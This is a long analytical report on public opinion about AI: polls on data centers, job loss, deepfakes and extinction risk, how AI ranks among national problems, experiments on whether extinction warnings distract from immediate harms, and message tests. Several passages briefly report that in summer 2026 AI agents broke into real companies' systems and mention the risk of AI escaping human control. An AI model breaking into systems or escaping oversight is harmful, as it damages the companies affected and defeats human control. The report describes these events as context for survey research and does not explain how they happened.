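Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, said in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* that people judge data centers like other big industrial projects, as "a mix of benefits and burdens". But "quality of life" is a vague term, and a person who dislikes data centers for any reason is likely to say that one would make the neighborhood worse. Part of the link may therefore come from measuring the same dislike twice.

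The January figures on support are also out of date. When Politico repeated its poll in July, 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. The reasons had changed less. In Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), from August, resources and costs still came first when people had to choose. When asked what sort of data center they would build, people cared more about its water use than about permanent jobs.

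### In people's own words

Open-ended questions let people name any harm instead of choosing from a list, but the best-known examples come from unusual groups. Anthropic interviewed 81,000 users of its Claude models, and job loss and cognitive dependency were again among their top fears. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% said existential risk, which covers extinction and other permanent catastrophes, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

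That headline goes too far because the researchers could name only one worry, so the other 97% may include many who put extinction second. AI researchers and Claude users also don't represent the public. The open-ended answers Change Research collected about water, power and data centers are closer to what ordinary Americans worry about.

### AI among the causes of extinction

Pollsters have also asked what might cause human extinction. In August 2025 YouGov showed 1,128 American adults a list of 11 possible causes and let them pick up to three. Nuclear war came first with 55%, then climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Robots or AI came fifth with 16%.

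Six weeks later, YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) repeated the question at the end of a survey about God and the end of the world. AI fell to seventh with 12%, behind a volcano or tsunami and a religious apocalypse. The 4-point drop is about as large as chance alone could produce.

For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. AI was mentioned by 9%, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. When YouGov put AI on a list for the British public in 2023, about 17% picked it.

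The gap is larger than it looks, because almost everyone in the 2024 study gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents picked about two on average. The extra answers should have made AI's share higher in 2024. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may worry that writing it down would look silly.

Elsey and Moss's results also show how grouping answers can change a ranking. Climate change came first as a single category, but when they combined all kinds of war and weapons of mass destruction, that group reached 75%, ahead of 65% for all environmental causes together.

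A limit of three picks can distort comparisons between parties too. In YouGov's August list, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, even though liberals express more concern when YouGov asks about AI alone. Democrats had fewer picks left for other issues because 56% of them used one on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. The gap on AI is small enough to be due to chance, but Elsey and Moss suspected the same effect among supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK, who mentioned AI more often and climate change less often than other voters.

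AI ranks higher relative to asteroids when people rate each cause of extinction separately. In a 2023 YouGov survey, nearly half of Americans were concerned that AI would cause human extinction, compared with 37% for an asteroid. However, that survey measured concern, while the 2025 list measured perceived likelihood, and the two can differ. In 2023, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

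These rankings also change with the news. In January 2022, YouGov's *Human extinction* (2022) ranked AI below a religious apocalypse, which 5% of Britons picked. Nuclear war was picked by 43%, and YouGov found that this share had risen to 61% after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

The sharpest rise for AI comes from an open-ended survey question by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of existential risks. Since 2022, it has asked Americans to name three events that could cause extinction within 100 years. The share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025 (*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*). In the latest wave, after a summer of news about rogue AI agents, the share was 34%.

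Each wave has only 300 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. The group calls its method rough and puts little weight on the exact 34%. The 10-point rise is more than sampling error would usually produce, but Prolific users may follow AI news more closely than most people. That could also explain why 24% named AI unprompted in December 2025, even though only 12–16% had picked it from YouGov's lists a few months earlier.

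### Which orderings hold

Three surveys asked about enough harms to compare their rankings. The percentages for YouGov count only the "very concerned".

| Survey | What people did | Job loss | Deepfakes or misinformation | Rogue AI, superintelligence or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis M., October 2025 | Rated 16 concerns | 4th | 1st | 13th |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Flagged any of 20 harms, then rated them | 1st (64%) | 3rd (52%) | Last (27%) |
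| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Rated 10 of 15 harms | 11th (45%) | 1st (63%) | Asked separately (18%) |

Deepfakes or misinformation rank above extinction or loss of control in all three surveys. Job loss does too, though the evidence for this is weaker in Clearer Thinking's study. All three surveys predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Quinnipiac's September poll suggests that human misuse still worries more people than autonomous AI does, but no later survey has repeated the longer lists of harms. Through 2025, AI ranked below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as a cause of extinction in both countries.

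The order of the concrete harms varies much more between polls. Job loss ranks above misinformation in Anthropic's survey and below it in the other two. Electricity ranks first when the subject is data centers, but well below jobs when people consider a wider range of effects.

Children's safety is the largest omission from both YouGov's and Clearer Thinking's lists of harms. Many people would probably have chosen it. When Anthropic asked about eight areas where the government might act on AI, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%) were the only two where a majority wanted the government to play more than a minimal role.

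## Where AI ranks among all national problems

Few Americans name any of AI's harms when pollsters ask for the country's biggest problem. Gallup's monthly table, *Most Important Problem*, put "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI, at 1% in October 2026. Another 1% named unemployment or jobs, and 17% named the cost of living. Children's needs and energy each drew less than half a percent.

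Gallup (2026) takes answers in people's own words and sorts them into categories. People can name more than one problem, so the percentages added up to 136% in April 2024 (Gallup, 2024). That month, 1% of people already named technology.

AI does little better when people can give several answers. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) let people write down up to five issues for the government to prioritize in 2026. AI was not among the ten issues mentioned most often. About seven in ten people mentioned at least one economic issue, 44% mentioned immigration, and 41% mentioned health care.

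Evidence from other countries is more limited but similar. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, AI ranked below unemployment, although people who put unemployment first may have been thinking of jobs lost to AI. Gallup also asked its question in 107 countries in 2025. In the median country, 23% named the economy, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

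### What the 1% misses

Gallup's categories can hide worries about AI. A translator who fears that AI will lower his pay might name "the economy" as the country's biggest problem, and a woman who blames a new data center for her power bill might name "the cost of living". Gallup would count neither answer under technology.

Many voters may connect AI with the cost of living. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* argues that voters see the two as a single threat, in which an elite that already has the advantage uses new technology to extend it. However, the presentation also argues for large economic programs, and it includes no question that directly asks people whether they connect the two. The evidence is firmer for electricity. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* cites polls in which many people link data centers to higher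 electric bills and living costs, and says candidates have combined all three issues into one story.

The size of the other categories limits how much worry about AI they can contain. If everyone who named unemployment or jobs in October had AI in mind, AI's share would rise from 1% to only about 2%, though people who fear for their jobs may also answer "the economy". The cost-of-living category could include more worry about AI. If one in ten of the people who named it were thinking of data centers, they would make up 1.7% of the public, more than the whole technology category. Gallup doesn't ask what they had in mind. The categories for children's needs and energy could include very little, because so few people named either.

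Unlike someone worried about concrete harms, a person whose greatest fear is that AI will wipe out humanity has no reason to answer "the cost of living". That person would probably say "AI", which Gallup would probably file under technology. The 1% is therefore close to a maximum for the share of people who put extinction from AI first, but a minimum for concrete harms.

### What happens when people choose from a list

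Pew has shown that giving people a list of issues strongly affects their answers. In its *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026), Pew asked which one issue people would most like to hear congressional candidates talk about. One group of 1,793 adults answered in their own words, and another group of 1,761 picked from five issues or wrote in something else.

When people answered in their own words, 27% named an economic issue, 4% health care and 2% technology or AI. When they chose from a list, 47% picked the economy and 19% health care. AI wasn't on the list, and it doesn't appear among the write-in answers that Pew Research Center reports separately. The share who gave no answer or weren't sure fell from 27% without the list to 2% with it. Many people seem to have had no issue in mind until they saw one they recognized.

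The polling firm Echelon Insights regularly asks voters to pick the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country. Until recently, the poll couldn't show whether more voters were choosing AI. Its list had 15 issues in October 2025, none of them AI (Echelon Insights, 2025), and still had 15 in February 2026 (Echelon Insights, *February 2026 Omnibus Topline*, 2026). By May the list had 16, including AI. That month, 2% of voters ranked AI first and another 2% ranked it second, according to results published by the news outlet Puck (2026). The figures were 1% and 3% in June (Echelon Insights, 2026), and 2% and 2% in July, in results also published by Puck.

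AI's combined 4% is far below the 45% who chose the cost of living in July, but abortion and gun rights each drew only 2%, and education drew no more than that. American politicians still can't safely ignore guns or abortion, because both issues have committed minorities who vote, give money and join organizations. A poll of the whole electorate can easily miss such groups. AI may have a similar minority despite its low rank, but the 4% doesn't show that it does.

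AI also ranks low on longer lists of issues, but it has been rising. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th of 39 issues by importance, and it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. The rise is good news for organizers, though an issue that starts near the bottom has more room to move up.

Many more people express concern about AI when they rate each issue separately. In Fox News's March poll, 66% were extremely or very concerned about AI, up from 56% in 2023. AI still tied with the prospect of an Iranian nuclear bomb for tenth of the 13 issues reported, behind unemployment and gas prices.

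Shortly before the November midterms, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues mattered to their vote. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 85% counted the economy among the most important, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. These figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent counted more than three of the five issues among the most important. The 35% therefore includes many people who would rank AI well below other issues.

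| Poll | What people did | AI | Economy or living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, October 2026 | Named the country's biggest problem | 1% (technology) | 17% (cost of living) |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | Named one issue candidates should discuss | 2% (technology or AI) | 27% (economy) |
| Puck, July 2026 | Picked the two biggest issues from 16 | 4% | 45% (cost of living) |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes, October 2026 | Said which issues were most important to their vote | 35% | 85% (economy) |
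| Fox News, March 2026 | Rated their concern about each issue | 66% | 86% (inflation) |

AI's figure is about three-quarters of inflation's when polls ask people to rate their concern, but less than a tenth of the figure for the cost of living when people have to choose among problems. A campaigner who quotes the first comparison and a politician who relies on the second can both be reading their polls correctly.

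In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centers, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. The AI share was almost the same among Democratic and Republican staffers. Wlezien argues that politicians respond to opinion mainly on issues they think voters care about. If so, few of the people advising Congress that spring saw a reason to respond to opinion on AI.

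Data centers are a stronger concern for voters than AI as a whole. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest in an October Gallup poll of voters' priorities. According to EconoTimes, 47% of registered voters in that poll called the situation in Iran extremely important to their vote for Congress, and 30% said the same of data-center construction. The 30% counts only the strongest answer, so it may well represent more intense feeling than AP-NORC's 35% for AI.

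More people dislike data centers than feel strongly about them. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of voters dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area, about twice the share in Gallup's poll who called the issue extremely important.

### Expecting extinction without ranking AI

The online magazine The Argument asked the same people about extinction and about their priorities, which few other pollsters have done. Jain reports that 27% of its 3,008 voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The headline about voters who "don't care" refers to the quarter of all respondents who thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

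These three percentages are enough to fill in the rest of the table by subtraction.

| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not say extinction was likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Of the 27% of people who thought extinction likely, about 7% ranked AI as a priority (2 of the 27 percentage points). Among the other 73%, 5% did (4 of the 73 points). On these figures, people who think extinction likely are barely more likely than others to treat AI as a priority.

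Rounding makes even that small difference uncertain. The 2% comes from subtracting 25% from 27%, and each of those figures could be off by up to half a point, so the true value could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. If it is 1%, about 4% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI, compared with as many as 7% of the others. If it is 3%, the share is 11%, compared with as few as 3% of the others. People who expect extinction could therefore be about half as likely as others to rank AI, or about three times as likely.

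Sampling error adds to the doubt. About 810 people thought extinction likely, and with groups of this size, the 2-point gap between 7% and 5% has a margin of error of about 2 points.

Even allowing for rounding, at least 89% of the people who thought extinction likely did not include AI in their top two issues.

People who leave AI out of their top two problems may still care about it. A voter who can't pay for her insulin may put health care and the cost of living first and AI third, and the poll would count her with people who never think about AI. Another may expect extinction in several hundred years, or believe that nothing can prevent it. Others may have called extinction "likely" without having thought much about the question before. An organizer would need a different approach for each of these groups, but answers to a top-two question don't show who belongs to which.

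The gap between expecting a harm and ranking it as the top national problem also appears with job loss, which is easier to picture than extinction. At least 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs or job opportunities, but 1% name unemployment or jobs as the country's biggest problem.

### The case that a crisis would change this

Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks AI's low salience could change quickly. He argues that AI remains theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worried that it would take "a crisis" to make the issue salient.

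As evidence, Jain points out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. That fits the idea that people want protection once they see a harm. But Americans have watched factories replace workers with machines for decades, so support for a ban in manufacturing may have little to do with AI.

His main comparison is with *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that protected the right to abortion nationwide. Ending *Roe* was unpopular even before the court overturned it in June 2022, but Jain says earlier polls gave little sign of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. That October, 42% of registered voters called abortion extremely important to their vote, second only to the economy at 49%, according to The Hill's *Economy, abortion, crime top voters' concerns before midterms*.

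Other shocks have had similar effects. Gallup (2022) found that 55% of voters called gun policy extremely important in June 2022, shortly after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, which tied it with the economy as their top priority. Even answers to the most-important-problem question shifted sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Most Important Problem Facing U.S* (2021) reports that 45% of Americans named the disease in April 2020, a few months after most of them had first heard of it.

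These precedents make a jump in AI's salience believable, but they also show how quickly attention can fade. Gun policy fell 17 points in the four months after the June poll, during which Congress passed a gun violence law. COVID-19 was down to 20% a year after its peak, although it was still the top problem. Abortion was the biggest issue for only 1% of voters in the July 2026 poll that Puck published. That question forced a choice and the 2022 one did not, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how far concern about abortion fell.

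Gasoline prices may be a better guide than *Roe* to the salience of electricity prices. In August 2006, 12% of registered voters told Pew Research Center that gas or energy prices were the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. In June 2018, 1% did. Millions of households notice a price rise without reading about it, but the issue may stop being salient when the price falls.

Jain's comparison between AI and *Roe* has a weakness. Voters angry that *Roe* was overturned knew which party's judges had done it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, although 67% disapprove of how Trump has handled it. A crisis could make AI important to voters without making it clear whom to punish. Jain says that anyone who claims to know the political implications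 is lying.

### What the summer of 2026 changed

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were a partial test of the crisis theory. Ortutay and Sanders wrote in October that the risk of AI escaping human control had been "emerging as a more pressing concern".

In Gallup's table, the share of respondents naming technology as the biggest national problem stayed near 1% from spring to October. Echelon's July poll ended on the 13th, too early to capture the effect of most of the news.

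A rise from 1% to 2% is within the noise, so Gallup's table might not show it. Noise would be unlikely to hide a rise to 3%, so the summer's news probably didn't triple the share of people who named technology as the top problem. It certainly produced nothing like the response to COVID-19.

Worry about AI rose over the longer period. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) found that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. In the Existential Risk Observatory's small surveys, more people also named AI as a possible cause of extinction. More people can see AI as dangerous and still rank it below the cost of living as a national problem.

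Defenders of the crisis theory can fairly reply that hardly anyone felt the summer's incidents, because the agents broke into computer systems and most voters lost no money or work as a result. But "felt" needs a clear definition, or any crisis that fails to raise salience can be dismissed afterwards as not felt enough. It can't mean personal experience, because very few of the voters who ranked gun policy first in June 2022 had any connection to Uvalde. They had seen news of children being killed, in a country that already had organized groups on both sides of the gun debate, while the summer's AI incidents had no comparable victims.

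Americans were also worried about a war and rising prices. In Gallup's table, the share naming an economic problem rose from 28% in July to 38% in August, then fell to 31% in September. In Kiley and colleagues' survey, 84% of voters called the economy very important to their vote, and concern about gas and energy prices was growing. On Wlezien's account of the question, AI could have come to matter more to many people that summer even if they named another problem that was getting worse at the same time.

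## Experiments on how warnings of extinction change concern

Experiments can show, on a small scale, how warnings of extinction affect public opinion. Researchers randomly choose who reads a warning, then ask everyone the same questions. If the readers' answers differ from the others' by more than chance would produce, the warning is the likely cause. Polls from before and after the summer of 2026 can't isolate the effect of such warnings, because prices, a war and other news about AI were changing at the same time.

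Much of the interest in these experiments comes from a dispute among people who worry about AI. According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of extinction draws concern away from the harm AI is already doing. If so, warnings about extinction make it harder for a group campaigning against deepfakes to keep the public concerned about them.

### Who thinks extinction is a distraction

The argument spread in 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the industry, replied in *Scientific American* that the real threat was what AI was already doing, such as causing wrongful arrests and producing deepfake pornography. An editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk served tech companies and got in the way of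 regulation. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have made similar arguments. Nick Clegg did too when he ran global affairs at Meta, which fits poorly with the claim that extinction talk serves tech companies.

Few of these critics explained how the distraction would work. One exception, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish which topics would lose attention. Attention to extinction could reduce attention to deepfakes or to something unrelated to AI, and it could also make people more interested in AI's other harms.

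Some who share the worry don't dismiss long-term risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take these risks seriously but want the debate to be about who is accountable for AI systems rather than about superintelligence.

Researchers have properly tested the hypothesis as a claim about what ordinary people worry about, but not as a claim about how newspapers, foundations and legislatures spend their time and money.

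### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered each study, putting their hypotheses on record in advance, so they couldn't quietly drop the ones that failed.

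Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, such as biased decisions, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if for the *New York Times*.

Participants then gave separate ratings for existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The likelihood question asked whether an outcome would happen within ten years, and the impact question asked how significant it would be if it did. A third question, labeled capability, asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about the two separately in Study 2. Study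 3 used all three questions.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
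| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four *p*-values would have fallen below 0.05 by chance alone. The adjusted *p*-values correct for this.

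Six of the seven ratings of immediate harms were higher among people who had read extinction headlines, though only one of these increases remained significant after the correction. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings should have been lower. Only the impact rating in Study 2 was. People who had read about extinction rated how much immediate harms would matter if they happened 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the significance threshold.

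Study 3 repeated that question with more people and found a small rise instead. A calculation from its *p*-values indicates that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely for any of its three ten-point ratings of immediate harms, so any distraction in this setting is slight.

The two impact results still differ by more than would usually happen by chance. In Study 2, half the participants were British, and every participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all the statements. Either difference could have contributed to the gap. The Study 2 result could also be a fluke, which would not be surprising with 69 hypotheses.

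The headlines' effect on views of extinction itself is less certain than the article's summary suggests. The effect is clear on the five-point capability scale but not on the ten-point one, and the evidence for it comes only from the question that Hoes and Gilardi had doubts about.

### Less likely, but no worse

In Study 3, people rated existential risks well below immediate harms on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. It seems odd to rate the end of humanity as no more significant than a flood of misinformation. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who gives mass job loss a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher. People who find extinction far-fetched may also struggle to rate its impact as if it had happened.

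Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are "much more concerned" about immediate harms, but their measure is closer to perceived likelihood than to stated concern, and polls on extinction show that the two can differ widely. The measure also has a ten-year limit. Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity in 2050 should rate extinction as unlikely within that period, yet may be more worried about it than the other participants.

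### What the headlines couldn't test

Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them through Prolific and balanced the samples by ideology and gender, but people who take surveys for money may not react to news as others do. The data are also from before AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Most people have now heard far more about the dangers of AI than they had in early 2024, so reading five headlines might change their views less.

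Rating each harm separately also doesn't make people choose between them. A forced choice would be a better test of the distraction hypothesis, which is that harms compete for people's concern. The first two studies did ask people to rank AI's outcomes, and Hoes and Gilardi write that bias, misinformation and job losses remained top priorities even for people who had read about extinction. But they give no figures for the rankings in the main text.

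The article also omits the results of two questions, which asked whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it. Those answers would be more useful to an organizer than another rating because they are closer to action. The published findings are about what people think AI might do.

### Whether one worry feeds another

The opposite of the distraction hypothesis is that worries about AI reinforce each other. This is plausible because learning about a new danger of a technology rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller. In Study 1, headlines about existential risk raised the capability rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points, about two-thirds as much as they raised it for existential risks. In Study 3, the spillover was about half, and it was not statistically significant after correction.

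Headlines about AI destroying humanity also present AI as very powerful, and this, rather than fear, may be the reason for the spillover. A reader who comes to believe AI is very powerful will rate it as more capable of almost anything. If headlines about AI's benefits also raised the rating for immediate harms, people were probably responding to AI's power and not its dangers.

In a statistical check, Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about existential risks and answers about immediate harms form two distinct clusters. This counts against the idea that people answer every question about AI based on a single overall feeling, though the clusters could still be related.

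An organizer who starts with concrete harms and hopes that people will later take up extinction needs to know whether reading about deepfakes or job losses makes people more worried about extinction. Some people who focus on extinction fear that it makes the public less worried about extinction and content with small fixes. Results from the group that read about immediate harms could help settle this, but the article's text reports only the effects of the headlines about existential risk. The article also doesn't cover children's safety or electricity prices, so any spillover to those harms is a guess.

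### Newspapers, funders and legislators

No experiment has tested the second version of the hypothesis, about institutions, and one would be hard to design. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the argument into steps. Its defenders need to show that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. They also need to show that these effects leave present harms neglected.

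Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on those risks, but the team acknowledges some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from a model's training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

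Part of their case comes from an analysis of what happened after the warnings of spring 2023. Google searches for most critics of present harms, and for the organizations they work with, held steady or rose. Funding also continued. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. The clearest evidence that the warnings distracted from present harms was Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction.

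These findings don't show what would have happened without the warnings. Foundations might have given even more, and ChatGPT had made every question about AI more prominent in those months. The analysis also ends in late 2023, well before most of the political fights over AI.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, wrote after the headline experiments came out that he had been wrong. He added that the argument had also been wrong about institutions, because campaigners on extinction and on present harms had often benefited from each other's work while refusing to cooperate. Others think the question is still open. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but not that they are evidence about funding or regulators' attention.

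### Frightening and hopeful warnings

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article focused on the dangers, one focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called the risk of extinction extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share calling it extremely low fell by two-thirds. The frightening article's readers also found it less credible than the hopeful article's readers found theirs, which reduced its effect.

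The frightening article had less of an advantage on policy. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased support slightly more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Its readers were more inclined to believe that regulation would work, and that belief seems to have affected support even more than fear did. The frightening article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to favor a pause.

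A campaign for a regulator would therefore benefit from explaining how the regulator could succeed, while a campaign for a pause may gain more from raising alarm. But this was one student's first experiment, and it used only one article for each emotion, so other differences between the articles might explain the results. The student acknowledged testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The links between feelings and policy views are also only correlations, because the student could control which article people read but not how they felt.

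Both the frightening article and the hopeful one made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI's risks in the next six months. The dissertation did not test an article about a concrete harm. Trippenbach and colleagues did compare themes in their message tests, and extinction performed worst.

Earlier experiments by the Existential Risk Observatory were cruder. In early 2023 the group showed news articles and videos about extinction from AI to 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten batches of 50, and questioned them before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the article or video, 26% to 64% of participants moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it to the list.

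The researchers had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from participants guessing the hoped-for result when they were asked the same question before and after a warning. With 50 people per batch, a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so much of the variation between articles could be noise. The researchers didn't check how long the effect lasted.

### An evening at Harvard

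A longer and more personal warning might change concern more than a headline does. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections and drawing out his argument. Audience members then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

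The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%, though 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. People picked from seven ranges, so a few people changing their answers could move the median from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. People also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which makes disaster more likely than it would be if governments stepped in.

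The audience was not representative of the public. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with that title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys. Some may have given higher answers afterward because they had just spent an hour listening to the speaker, who was also one of the two people analyzing the results.

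The clearest change was in how strongly people agreed. The share who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, while total agreement rose by only 3 percentage points. An event like this may be better at turning sympathizers into committed supporters than at winning over skeptics, who mostly don't attend.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. These groups are too small to establish much, but it makes sense that people who already know the arguments have less reason to change their minds when they hear them again.

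## Tests of which messages would move people to act

Campaigners deciding whether to write about jobs, children or extinction can learn more from message tests than from polls on worry, which are a poor guide to that choice. In these tests, researchers show people several short appeals and ask which is the most persuasive, or record people's reactions second by second as they listen.

### Eighteen messages on six themes

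On October 20–21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI with 1,063 Americans online. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and extinction. They kept the messages similar in length so that none would stand out just for being longer.

The team used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Forced choices stop people from rating every message highly, and choosing from four is much easier than ranking 18.

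The simplest way to score a MaxDiff test is

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions with 4 messages per question, so each of the 18 messages was shown about 3,540 times. A message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times would score 500 / 3,540, or about 0.14. A message picked equally often as best and worst would score 0.

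Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as worst, and extinction had the lowest average score.

The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so the theme seems to work however a campaigner words it. Scores for the mental health messages varied far more. The message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" lowered their average, which would otherwise have been about zero.

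The messages also used different tactics. Some stressed a risk, while others appealed to consensus, pointed to what other people thought or told a story. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the theme mattered more than the tactic, though messages about jobs and children did best when they stressed a risk.

Older people with adult children responded most strongly to both of those themes. Even people without children ranked the children theme second. The inequality theme appealed most to people aged 25 to 34, and the theme of weapons of mass destruction appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract therefore slightly overstates the result when it calls extinction the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

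### How much the ranking can support

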